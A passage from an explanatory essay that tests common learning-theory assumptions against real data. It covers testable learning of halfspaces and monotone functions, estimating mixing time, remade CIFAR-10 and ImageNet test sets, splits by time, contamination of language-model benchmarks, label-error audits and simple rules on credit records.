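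Checking takes much more time for monotone functions. If n yes/no attributes are uniform, a known algorithm learns monotone functions agnostically in time 2^Õ(√n) for fixed ε. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that every tester-learner needs time 2^Ω(n). With 100 attributes and the hidden factors set to 1, the time increases from about 1,000 steps to about 10³⁰.

The list with stored coin tosses helps explain the difference. Monotonicity restricts the labels of two profiles only if one has every attribute that the other has. In a list of ten billion random profiles with 200 attributes, the chance that any such pair exists is about one in 100,000, so some monotone function almost certainly fits all the labels. A sample of 30,000 from the list will probably contain no repeats and will look like uniform inputs with random labels. The tester must accept such data because the assumption concerns only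 the inputs. Soundness then requires a nearly perfect predictor, but the learner has seen only 30,000 of the ten billion labels and can only guess the rest. Halfspaces avoid this problem because, with 200 attributes, they cannot fit arbitrary labels on more than 201 points.

### Checking the noise in labels

The tester for halfspaces makes no assumption about labels, so it still takes as long as agnostic learning. Goel and colleagues also test the noise. Their tester-learner must accept if the inputs are Gaussian and the labels come from a halfspace through the centre with Massart noise. Whenever it accepts, its predictor must be nearly optimal, even if those assumptions fail.

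The test starts with a candidate halfspace from any suitable learner and checks that no rival halfspace has noticeably lower error. Let D be the share of examples on which the candidate and a rival disagree, and W the share on which they disagree and the candidate is wrong. The rival's error exceeds the candidate's by D − 2W. If the candidate is the true halfspace and each label is flipped with probability at most 0.4, W is at most about 0.4D, so the rival's error is higher by at least about 0.2D.

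The tester must establish something similar for all rivals at once, without relying on the noise assumption. It divides the inputs into thin strips parallel to the candidate's boundary and checks moments within each strip. This shows that D is close to its Gaussian value, which depends only on the angle between the two boundaries. A related check on the misclassified examples limits W. Both checks take polynomial time if the cap on the flip rate is a fixed amount below one half.

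If the cap on the noise rate is exactly one half, the labels may be pure coin tosses. Every predictor is then equally good, so learning is trivial, but checking the noise assumption is hard. The tester must accept coin tosses, and it must not return a useless predictor when the labels have a hidden pattern. The lower bounds for agnostic learning rest on the difficulty of telling these two cases apart, so statistical query algorithms need d^Ω(1/ε²) time to check the assumption on data with d attributes.

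A bank could still save work by running the polynomial-time tester first and using the slower agnostic method only if the tester rejects. When the tester accepts, the predictor is nearly optimal on the bank's own files, even if those files are not IID. Applying that result to future loans still requires the usual assumptions.

Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, allow the boundary to lie away from the centre, as it would if defaults were rare. Their algorithm's running time is d raised to a power of log(1/ε), which broadly matches the known lower bound for learning without a check. They also show that checking itself adds running time. If the flip rate is capped at η, a statistical query tester-learner needs time of at least about d^(1/(1 − 2η)²), ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent is about 3 for η =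 0.2 and 25 for η = 0.4.

Before learning a halfspace, the bank may want to check whether any halfspace fits the data. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) gives a tester that can accept, reject or report that the inputs don't follow the expected Gaussian distribution, a response called a "tantrum". If it accepts or rejects, the answer is trustworthy for any input distribution, and it must not throw a tantrum if the inputs are Gaussian. A companion paper, *Testable Testing* (2026), defines such testers for properties in general.

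The halfspace tester needs on the order of n^(2/3) labels, or 10,000 for a million attributes, compared with about a million for a tester that works for any distribution and always gives an answer. But it needs labels for inputs it chooses, and a bank can't make up an applicant and observe whether he repays. With random labelled examples, n^(2/3) is a lower bound. About √n, or 1,000, would be enough if the inputs were certain to be standard Gaussian. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that this smaller number isn't enough if the inputs are Gaussian but their spread may differ slightly between directions.

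### Estimating mixing time from one trajectory

A reinforcement learner often has only one continuous record from which to estimate a process's mixing time, which measures how quickly the influence of its past states fades. The two-room process changes rooms about once in 1,000 steps, so a record of a million steps contains about 1,000 changes, give or take 32. The estimated mixing time is then typically within about 3% of the true one.

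If the learner sees 100 steps without a change of room, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of changing rooms is below 3% per step, so mixing takes at least about 75 steps. It cannot set an upper limit on the mixing time, because the process may never change rooms.

Even the long record may be misleading. If the process enters a third room with a probability of one in ten million per step, a million steps will miss that room about 90% of the time. If the process stays there for a very long time once it enters, the true mixing time is far longer than the estimate.

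An upper limit therefore requires other assumptions. Daniel Hsu, Aryeh Kontorovich and Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2015 how to compute a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single record. Their method assumes a finite set of states and a reversible process, which in the long run behaves the same forwards and backwards in time. They also proved that, in general, no method can estimate the mixing time to within a constant factor from a record much shorter than the number of states multiplied by the relaxation time. The relaxation time is the number of steps in which the slowest-fading effect of the starting state shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. With 1,000 states and a relaxation time of 500 steps, the record needs on the order of 500,000 steps.

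This agrees with another comment under Langford's post, that one can judge assumptions about the distribution by making assumptions about the model, and vice versa. The estimate also applies only to the policy that produced the record.

### The charge of circularity

No finite record can prove that data are IID, so the value of a guarantee that assumes it is open to question. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, argue that PAC learning is circular when the target is the true probability of an event. They call a derivation proper only if its premises are axioms, definitions, recorded observations or consequences of these, which rules out derivations that assume IID data.

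PAC error is the probability that the learner's answer differs from the target. Kim and Kang argue that if the target is the true probability of default, the learner can't count its errors, because a default is compatible with a true probability of 10% or 60%. It could count them only if it knew which loans had the same probability. Under the IID assumption they all do, so in Kim and Kang's view the assumption presupposes part of what the learner is trying to find out.

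Kim and Kang are right that the IID assumption is unproved, but it does not contain the conclusion. The assumption does not determine the default rate, since it supports an estimate of 20% when combined with one record and 40% when combined with another. Kim and Kang reply that the record affects only the estimate, while the error bound is the same for every record. That makes the guarantee conditional on the assumption rather than circular.

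A learner also doesn't have to see true probabilities to compare forecasts of them. Suppose the true default rate is 25% and the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 20% has an average loss of 0.19, and one of 40% has 0.21. The difference, 0.02, equals the difference between their squared distances from the true rate. With enough IID outcomes, the bank can therefore tell which forecast is closer without observing the true rate. The charge also doesn't apply to the usual PAC setting, where the target is a label that the learner can observe.

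Kim and Kang instead require the learner to derive, from its record alone, that its estimates will converge to the truth. They show that this is possible for the probability of a sentence in a finite, idealised collection of text, where the collection determines that probability. A bank's record does not include its future borrowers. To establish by this standard that its estimate of their default rate is even approximately right, the bank would have to derive this from its record without an assumption such as IID.

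## Experiments with remade test sets and splits by time

A bank cannot prove from its records that next year's borrowers will resemble last year's, but researchers can check how often such assumptions hold on other data. They can repeat the procedure that produced a dataset and see whether a predictor's error stays the same on the new data, or they can train a predictor on the older part of a dataset and test it on the newer part. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how much of any difference in error is likely to be due to chance.

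### Two datasets from one contest

*Which Assumptions are Reasonable?* calls the data for the physics task in the KDD Cup 2004 "plausibly IID". According to the University of Edinburgh's *Datasets for Data Mining*, the data consist of 50,000 training and 100,000 test examples from high-energy collision experiments. The task is to tell two types of particle apart using 78 unnamed numerical attributes.

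The case for IID depends on whether the measurements came from a real detector or a simulated one, which the description omits. Physicists often train classifiers on simulated collisions, such as those in the ATLAS collaboration's *Dataset from the ATLAS Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge 2014* (2014), made for a later contest. The simulator generates random proton collisions, then tracks the resulting particles through a virtual detector. If the settings stay fixed and every collision uses fresh random numbers, the examples are IID by construction. In a real accelerator, one collision hardly affects the next, but the detector ages and operators recalibrate it, so the distribution may change slightly from month to month.

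Simulated data may be IID and still differ from real data. *A Study of Time-Dependent CP-Violating Asymmetries and Flavor Oscillations*, from the BaBar experiment in California, shows one way to handle this. The physicists used only simulated data to train neural networks to tell B mesons from their antiparticles. They then measured the networks' share of wrong answers, w, on real data. Because they measured w on real data, a poor simulation could make the networks less accurate but could not bias the final result.

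The physicists rated each group of classified events by Q = ε(1 − 2w)², where ε is the group's share of all events and w is the fraction of the group classified wrongly. Multiplying Q by the total number of events gives roughly the effective sample size. If a method classifies 40% of events and gets 20% of those wrong, Q is 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.144, so 1,000 events are worth about 144 with known answers.

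The contest's other task was to predict which proteins are homologous to a given protein, or share its evolutionary origin. Its 145,751 training examples come in 153 blocks, each comparing about 1,000 candidates with one protein. Foussette, Hakenjos and Scholz (2004), in *KDD-Cup 2004*, describe the winning entry for one of the task's performance measures. They found that statistical properties "varied drastically from block to block".

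Zamar, Welch and colleagues (2004), in *Partial results for KDD cup 2004*, fitted separate decision trees to two of the blocks. After pruning, one tree used five of the 74 attributes and the other nine, but they had only attribute 3 in common. A pruned tree for the whole training set used 18 attributes, none of them attribute 3.

The data therefore contain far less information than the same number of independent examples would. If a predictor's losses have a correlation of 0.1 within a block and none between blocks, the formula for correlated examples, applied to each block, gives the 145,751 examples the value of about 1,500 independent ones. A random split of the examples would also divide blocks between the training and test data, whereas the contest's test set consisted of new blocks. Zamar and colleagues kept the blocks whole, and in one version they left out a single block at a time.

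Because the blocks differed, Foussette and colleagues trained a separate model for each new block on the most similar old blocks and combined its ranking with that of a global classifier. The contest scored each entry by the rank of the last true homologue in each block, averaged over blocks, so lower was better. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, gave an estimate of 37.1, but the test score was 45.6. Part of the gap may have come from choosing the number of similar blocks by cross-validation too. An average over 153 very different blocks is also imprecise.

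### Remaking CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are public datasets with a fixed test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, remade the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that had been heavily used for almost ten years. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet has larger pictures in a thousand classes.

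The pictures in CIFAR-10 come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. To choose new pictures, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*) first traced every CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword, because the mix of keywords is unusual. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber".

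One author then did the job of the original student labellers, selecting about 9,000 candidates according to the students' instruction sheet. Another checked the selections, as the original researchers had checked the students' work. They drew about 2,000 of the approved pictures, matching the original mix of keywords, and removed near-duplicates of old pictures. They ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was complete.

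For ImageNet, the team collected pictures from Flickr that were uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk selected the pictures that showed a given object from grids of 48, as workers had done for the original dataset. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. The team included original pictures in the grids, estimated how their selection frequencies were distributed in each class, and drew ten new pictures per class to match that distribution.

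| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on a bell-curve scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
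| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drops were equal to about five years of progress. But the rankings hardly changed. The best model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, the fourth-best came first, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, stayed in 64th place.

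The models that did best on the old tests also tended to lose the least accuracy on the new ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and about 1.1 for ImageNet. Much of this pattern comes from the percentage scale, because slightly harder pictures don't affect a model with 2% errors and one with 14% errors equally. The last column of the table converts each accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale, the three CIFAR-10 models lost nearly the same amount.

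Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce such a pattern, though they don't present it as the true explanation. Every picture has a difficulty, the difficulties follow a bell curve, and a classifier is right if its skill exceeds the difficulty plus some random noise. If the new pictures are all harder by the same amount, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the bell-curve scale and the ranking stays the same. The model assumes that classifiers differ only in overall skill. If one classifier were better at animals and another at vehicles, their ranking could change when the new set contained more vehicles. The assumption has some support on CIFAR-10, where the neural networks made many of the same mistakes.

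### Chance, tuning or different pictures

To find out why accuracy fell, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new test errors into three parts. Let D be the distribution behind the old test set and D′ the distribution behind the new one. Then

old test error − new test error = (old test error − risk on D) + (risk on D − risk on D′) + (risk on D′ − new test error).

The difference between the risk on D′ and the new test error is pure sampling error, because the models existed before the new pictures did. Sampling error cannot explain the drop, since with 10,000 pictures, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of a sampling error of 11 points below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

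The adaptivity gap is the difference between the old test error and the risk on D. A test set gives a fair estimate only for predictors that do not depend on it, but researchers had tuned their models on these test sets for years. If this tuning had mainly fitted models to quirks of the old pictures, later models should have gained less and less on the new ones, but they did not. Re-tuning the models' settings also recovered only about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. However, tuning could have inflated all the scores by a similar amount, which the experiment would not reveal.

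Two things may explain why years of tuning did so little damage. By the union bound, 10,000 test pictures are enough to measure a million models to within 3 points at 95% confidence, if researchers fix all the models in advance. In practice, researchers choose each model after seeing earlier scores, so the bound has to cover every model they might have tried, which is a far larger number. Recht and colleagues suggest that the usual training methods may still produce few enough distinct models for a bound of this kind to hold. Researchers also use test scores in a limited way, mostly building on the models that set new records, and this may help too.

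Kaggle contests allow a more direct check. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, while a hidden part decides the final ranking. If the organisers divide the test data at random, the two parts have the same distribution, so only tuning to the visible scores can make the scores differ systematically. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

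The difference between the risks on D and D′ is therefore the most likely explanation for the drops. To see how much the selection of pictures matters, Recht and colleagues drew two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates. They checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 71%.

| How the team chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
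|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random among those with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Average accuracy differs by about 14 points across the three sets, as much as it does across all the tested neural networks that were better than AlexNet. All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures from one source, and one could reasonably describe any of them as a sample of "ImageNet pictures". Learning theory's guarantees treat the distribution as given, but here it depended on details of the labelling procedure that few users of the benchmark would know.

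### A bias in matching the pictures

Models were still 11.7 points less accurate on the set that matched the original selection frequencies (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*). Engstrom and colleagues traced most of this drop to the matching itself. Recht and colleagues had used about ten workers per picture, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The original pictures had already passed a quality filter and the Flickr candidates had not, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be luck for a candidate than for an original picture.

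Suppose that workers select easy pictures 90% of the time and hard ones 60% of the time, and that 80% of the originals but only 20% of the candidates are easy. Among pictures that exactly eight of ten workers selected, the true selection frequency averages 86% for the originals and 69% for the candidates. Matching pictures by their observed selection frequencies will therefore produce a harder test set, and comparing those frequencies cannot reveal the problem because matching has made them equal.

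To check for this, Engstrom and colleagues took new readings by showing each picture to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new pictures, whereas in the earlier readings it had been 71% for the originals and 73% for the new pictures. Both averages rose partly because the researchers screened the workers in the second experiment and changed the mix of pictures in each grid. To rule out these changes as the cause of the reversal, they also analysed the original votes.

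After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the bias, 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. More workers per picture would have reduced the bias but not eliminated it. In their simplified, illustrative model, matching a set with ten workers per picture is equivalent to taking 29% of its pictures from the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the share is 9%.

The correction weakens the claim that image classifiers fail on almost identical data, at least for ImageNet. It does not apply to CIFAR-10, where the team matched keywords instead of selection frequencies. It also doesn't suggest that tuning caused the drop, although tuning could explain some of the remaining 3.6 points. The bias shows how hard it is to draw from the same distribution twice. A careful team documented every step and still introduced a difference that accounted for about 8 points of the drop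 in accuracy, while the sampling error of its new test set was about 1 point.

Comparisons between models are more robust than individual accuracies because models tend to fail on the same pictures. Suppose two classifiers are each right about 80% of the time, and exactly one of them is right on 4% of pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the typical sampling error is 0.4 points for each accuracy but 0.2 points for the difference between them. If a change of distribution makes both classifiers fail on the same additional pictures, both accuracies fall but the difference stays the same.

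This argument is weaker for small improvements. The 2018 experiment on CIFAR-10 tested Cutout, a technique that hides random patches of the training pictures. For one network, Cutout raised accuracy by 0.12 points on the old test set but by about 1.5 points on the new one. A researcher who relied on the old test set alone might have judged Cutout hardly worth using.

### Splits by time

In the image experiments, the team tried to keep the distribution the same. A bank, by contrast, trains its predictor on old loans and uses it on later borrowers, and a random split of its files conceals the effect of that time gap. If the files cover 2015 to 2024, a random test set contains loans from every year, and for each of them the training data include other loans made in the same month. Those loans help the predictor on the test, but it won't have such loans to learn from when the bank uses it on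 new borrowers.

TabReD, a benchmark that Ivan Rubachev and colleagues released in 2024, consists of eight industry datasets with the dates needed to split them by time. The data are tables, like the bank's files, with more attributes than most academic datasets of tables. The split by time and the extra attributes changed the ranking of methods. Simple neural networks and boosted decision trees did best, while several more elaborate methods lost the advantage they had shown on older benchmarks. This may be partly because some methods depend heavily on finding similar examples in the training data, which is easier when those examples come from the same period. Rankings can therefore change when the distribution does, even though they stayed stable on ImageNet.

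A split by time can also cause problems. Besides a test set, the bank needs validation data to choose between models and decide when to stop training. Suppose it tests on loans from 2025. Training on 2015 to 2023 and validating on 2024 imitates the task of predicting the next year, but the training data then end a full year before the test period begins, and the bank may choose a model that suits the peculiarities of 2024.

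In 2025, Hao-Run Cai and Han-Jia Ye found that this can lead to worse models. Even choosing the validation examples at random from the whole period before the test gave significantly better results on later data. The bank would then also train on most of the loans from 2024. A random validation set probably underestimates next year's error, but it can still be the better way to choose a model. The test set must still come from a later period, because only later data can be used to measure how much accuracy declines with time.

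### New questions for language models

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the questions and answers of a public test. A model may therefore have learned from the test before anyone tunes it, so its score may not reflect its performance on new questions.

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote a new version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They tried to match the originals in the number of steps, the size of the answers and the share of people who could solve them. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the most capable models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to reproduce the original questions word for word tended to lose more, which suggests these models had partly memorised the test.

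Slightly harder questions could also lower scores, as they did for ImageNet. But they should affect models of similar ability similarly, so they do not easily explain why some families of models lost so much more than others. Uneven losses can also change a ranking. A model that leads another by 5 points on the old questions ends up 3 points behind if it loses 8 points on the new ones and the other loses none.

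Another approach is to test a model on problems written after it was trained. Mislav Balunović and colleagues did this in 2025 with MathArena, which tests models on mathematics contests soon after the problems appear. They found strong signs that models had already seen problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school contest. A model cannot have memorised the answers to new problems, but each year's contest may be easier or harder than the last. Models therefore need to take the same new contest for a fair comparison, and a fall in one model's score from one year to the next is not by itself evidence of memorisation.

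## Audits of labels, simple rules and inputs in real datasets

The experiments with remade test sets mostly treated the recorded answers as correct. The "no noise" assumption requires the answers to be correct and some predictor in the class to reproduce them all. A recorded answer can be wrong, which more careful labelling corrects. A question may also have several right answers or none, and more careful labelling can't settle that.

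### Wrong labels in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a classifier to flag examples where another class looked much more probable than the recorded one. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was reviewed. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard.

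The error rate averaged at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. It was 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for ImageNet.

These figures combine several kinds of problem. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed, the workers agreed on a different label for only 1,428. Another 597 pictures showed both the recorded object and the proposed one, 293 showed neither, and the workers reached no majority on 598.

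Experts then reviewed about 1,900 ImageNet pictures, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the crowd workers' five. They found problems with 16% of the labels the classifier had not flagged, which puts the share of problem labels in ImageNet near 20%. Weighting their findings by the share of flagged pictures gives a rough breakdown of the whole dataset. The recorded and proposed labels are both right for 9% or 10% of pictures, only the proposed label is right for about 5%, and neither is right for 4% or 5%. About half of the problem pictures therefore have more than one correct label.

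Correcting the test set hardly changed the ranking of 34 models, but the ranking almost reversed on the 1,428 relabelled pictures alone. The large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. If so, the mistakes depend on the picture, and the model of random label flips doesn't describe them well. The comparison is biased, though, because the study used ResNet-50 to help select these pictures and propose the corrections, which partly explains that network's rise from 20th place to second.

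### Answer keys for language models

Tests for language models also contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) classified errors by hand in a sample from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. *Jais 3* (2026) cites that audit's estimate and also reports an audit of Arabic benchmarks. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), five copies of a model reviewed a test of medical calculations, and an answer counted as a likely error if at least four copies flagged it.

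In coding benchmarks, a model must change a program so that hidden tests pass. Software engineers examined one such benchmark for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Software engineers also examined the benchmark recommended to replace it, for OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Share with serious flaws |
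|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A sample, by hand | 6.5% |
| Arabic benchmarks | 69,168 questions, reviewing those that at least one selected model failed | 5.3% |
| Medical calculations | All 1,047 test questions | 26.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because a model often failed them | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks, reviewing 286 that a filter had flagged | 27.4% (model agents and a researcher) or 34.1% (engineers) |

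The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified overstates the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark, because the audit examined tasks that models often failed, and models tend to fail flawed tasks. Many of the hidden tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. If the 362 unexamined tasks were all sound, 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed.

Selecting hard questions can also raise the share of questions in a benchmark that have a wrong answer key. Suppose that 3% of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and that the benchmark keeps only questions that current models fail. If models solve 90% of the sound questions, 97 of those remain, along with all 30 that have a wrong key. The share with a wrong key rises from 3% to 24%.

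Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, used a filter of this kind. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, estimate an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The research company FutureHouse checked 321 chemistry and biology questions against the literature. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports FutureHouse's finding that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the benchmark's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

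*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the entire exam. It accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not every revised question had a wrong answer, since some of the recorded flaws were in the explanation that accompanies the answer. But eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

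Badly posed questions can be far more common than wrong answer keys. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong in samples from fifteen benchmarks. Among the 3,062 questions from the fourteen text benchmarks, they found 310 badly posed questions and 26 wrong keys. One arithmetic problem begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to twenty. A reading test includes the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" These counts are lower limits because the method misses any flawed question for which every model's answer matches the key.

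Auditors also disagree about what counts as an error, especially when the label records a preference. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a test set in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. With one model as judge, 191 errors were confirmed. The number fell to 118 when a second model had to agree, and to 38 when all three had to agree.

On a sound question, stronger models are right more often than weaker ones, so if they are marked wrong more often, the answer key may be wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used this idea to flag 874 of about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks, based on the answers of 114 models. A language model classified 81% of the flagged questions as having a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the rest. If these classifications are correct, 6% or 7% of all the questions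 were flawed. Some errors came from older datasets that the benchmark makers had copied without checking.

Even many wrong answers in a benchmark's key may not change how it ranks models. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a model to audit 612 medical questions, mostly ones on which leading models disagreed or that all twelve tested models had missed. Removing the 125 questions the audit flagged raised every model's score by two or three points and left the order of the twelve unchanged, apart from one near-tie. On 94 questions, at least eight models gave the same answer in conflict with the key, but the audit rejected the key on only 59 of these, so agreement among models doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

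### Questions on which people disagree

*Which Assumptions are Reasonable?* rates "no noise" as rarely reasonable because, in most problems, the correct prediction given the inputs is "fundamentally ambiguous". This implies that the lowest error any predictor could achieve, called the Bayes error, is usually above zero. If 30% of borrowers with identical files default, even the best predictor is wrong on 30% of them, and better record-keeping will not lower that error unless it adds new attributes.

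One way to estimate the Bayes error is to have many people label each item. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses the fact that, for yes/no labels, the Bayes error is the average probability of the less probable label. The estimate needs many labels per item, or a correction for having few. If opinion on an item is evenly split, the true probability of either label is 50%, but with five labels the minority share is at most 40% and averages 31%.

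For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 51 per picture. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, shows how people's judgements of each picture were divided. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that some of the pictures with the most uncertain labels were clear but originally mislabelled, while others were hard for anyone to recognise.

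*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) explains that disagreement among the participants in CIFAR-10H overstates the Bayes error. The participants saw pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels effectively come from people who saw the pictures before they were shrunk. A network can learn to use details in a shrunken picture that people overlook, so a picture that looks ambiguous to a person may still determine its label.

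Language data support Langford's view more strongly. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of the 4,645 items in their ChaosNLI dataset. In two of its three parts, people read a short context and judge whether a statement about it is definitely true, definitely false or neither. One context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement says that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people labeled the statement definitely true, and the other 50 labeled it neither true nor false with certainty.

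For those two parts, the researchers deliberately chose items on which only three of the original five labellers agreed. With 100 labels per item, the majority answer changed for 25% of the items in one part and 32% in the other. This is about what you would expect from small panels. If 60% of people favour one of two answers, a panel of five will have a majority for the other answer 32% of the time. The items whose majority changed make up about 4% and 5% of the full datasets they came from.

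Some of the new majorities were very large. Three of the five original labellers had decided that a woman wearing headphones was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new labellers disagreed. The language models of the time were nearly perfect on items with high agreement and barely better than guessing on items with low agreement. Low scores on the low-agreement items may therefore be due to the questions as much as the models.

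Langford's rating is right if "no noise" means no wrong labels, since even MNIST has some. But MNIST's error rate of 0.15% is low enough for Kearns and Li's method of learning from many small batches. Langford's stated reason fits some problems better than others. Arithmetic questions and clear photographs usually have a definite answer, and most of their noise comes from careless labelling or wording. Ambiguity is more common in judgements about language and in forecasts of events that the recorded inputs don't determine, such as whether a borrower will lose a job next year.

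### One-attribute rules and short lists

In a 1993 paper, *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Robert Holte compared his program 1R with C4, a leading program for growing decision trees, on 16 datasets. For each attribute, 1R makes a rule that predicts the most common label for each value or range of values. It then keeps the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

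On average, 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4, but without two of the datasets the gap was 3.1 points. One of those two was a chess endgame, where the outcome follows exactly from the position. 1R scored 67.6% on it and C4 scored 99.2%. On voting records from the US Congress, 1R predicted members' party from a single vote with 95.2% accuracy, and C4 reached 95.6%.

A small gap can also mean that neither method has learned much. On breast cancer recurrence data, 1R scored 68.7% and C4 72.0%, but always predicting "no recurrence" would have scored 70.3%.

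Decision lists, another of the simple forms in Langford's table, have done well on a harder social problem, predicting rearrest. In 2017, Elaine Angelino and colleagues published an algorithm that scores decision lists on training error and length, finds the best one for a dataset, and proves that no other list scores better. On data from Florida, it found a list with three conditions, based on age, sex and number of earlier offences, that predicted rearrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that courts used.

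Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr have tried to explain such results by studying the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a class whose loss is close to the best. They argue that when this set makes up a large share of the class, it is likely to contain a simple model. In their experiments on many public datasets, different learning methods tended to perform about equally well when that share was large.

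Semenova, Rudin, Parr and Harry Chen connect this with noisy labels in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). Noise makes a model's loss vary more from sample to sample, so complex models fit the training data much better than they predict new data. An analyst who compares models on held-out data will then choose a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best. Random label flips also narrow the measured gap between a complex rule and a simple one, as the formula for observed error implies.

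This supports Langford's claim that there are often "at least OK functions" of a simple form. PAC learning has the stronger requirement that the simple rule is always right. Noise makes it harder for other rules to outperform a simple rule, but it doesn't make the simple rule more correct.

### Monotone effects in credit records

Langford rated monotone targets as "often" reasonable. A public dataset of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, which I-Cheng Yeh and Che-hui Lien analysed in 2009, shows how closely real records can follow a monotone rule. It gives each customer's repayment status in September 2005 and whether they defaulted the following month.

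| Months behind with payments | Customers | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,688 | 34% |
| 2 | 2,667 | 69% |
| 3 | 322 | 76% |
| 4 | 76 | 68% |
| 5 or more | 65 | 57% |

The default rate doubles from one month overdue to two, rises again at three and then falls by more than chance would usually produce. One possible reason is that the bank had already closed the worst of the long-overdue accounts, so those still open were a selected group.

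Requiring the curve never to fall would have almost no effect on accuracy. The best-fitting monotone curve gives a 72% default rate to everyone who is at least three months behind. This changes the estimates for 463 customers, or 1.5% of the total. Their yes/no predictions stay the same, because more than half of each group defaulted.

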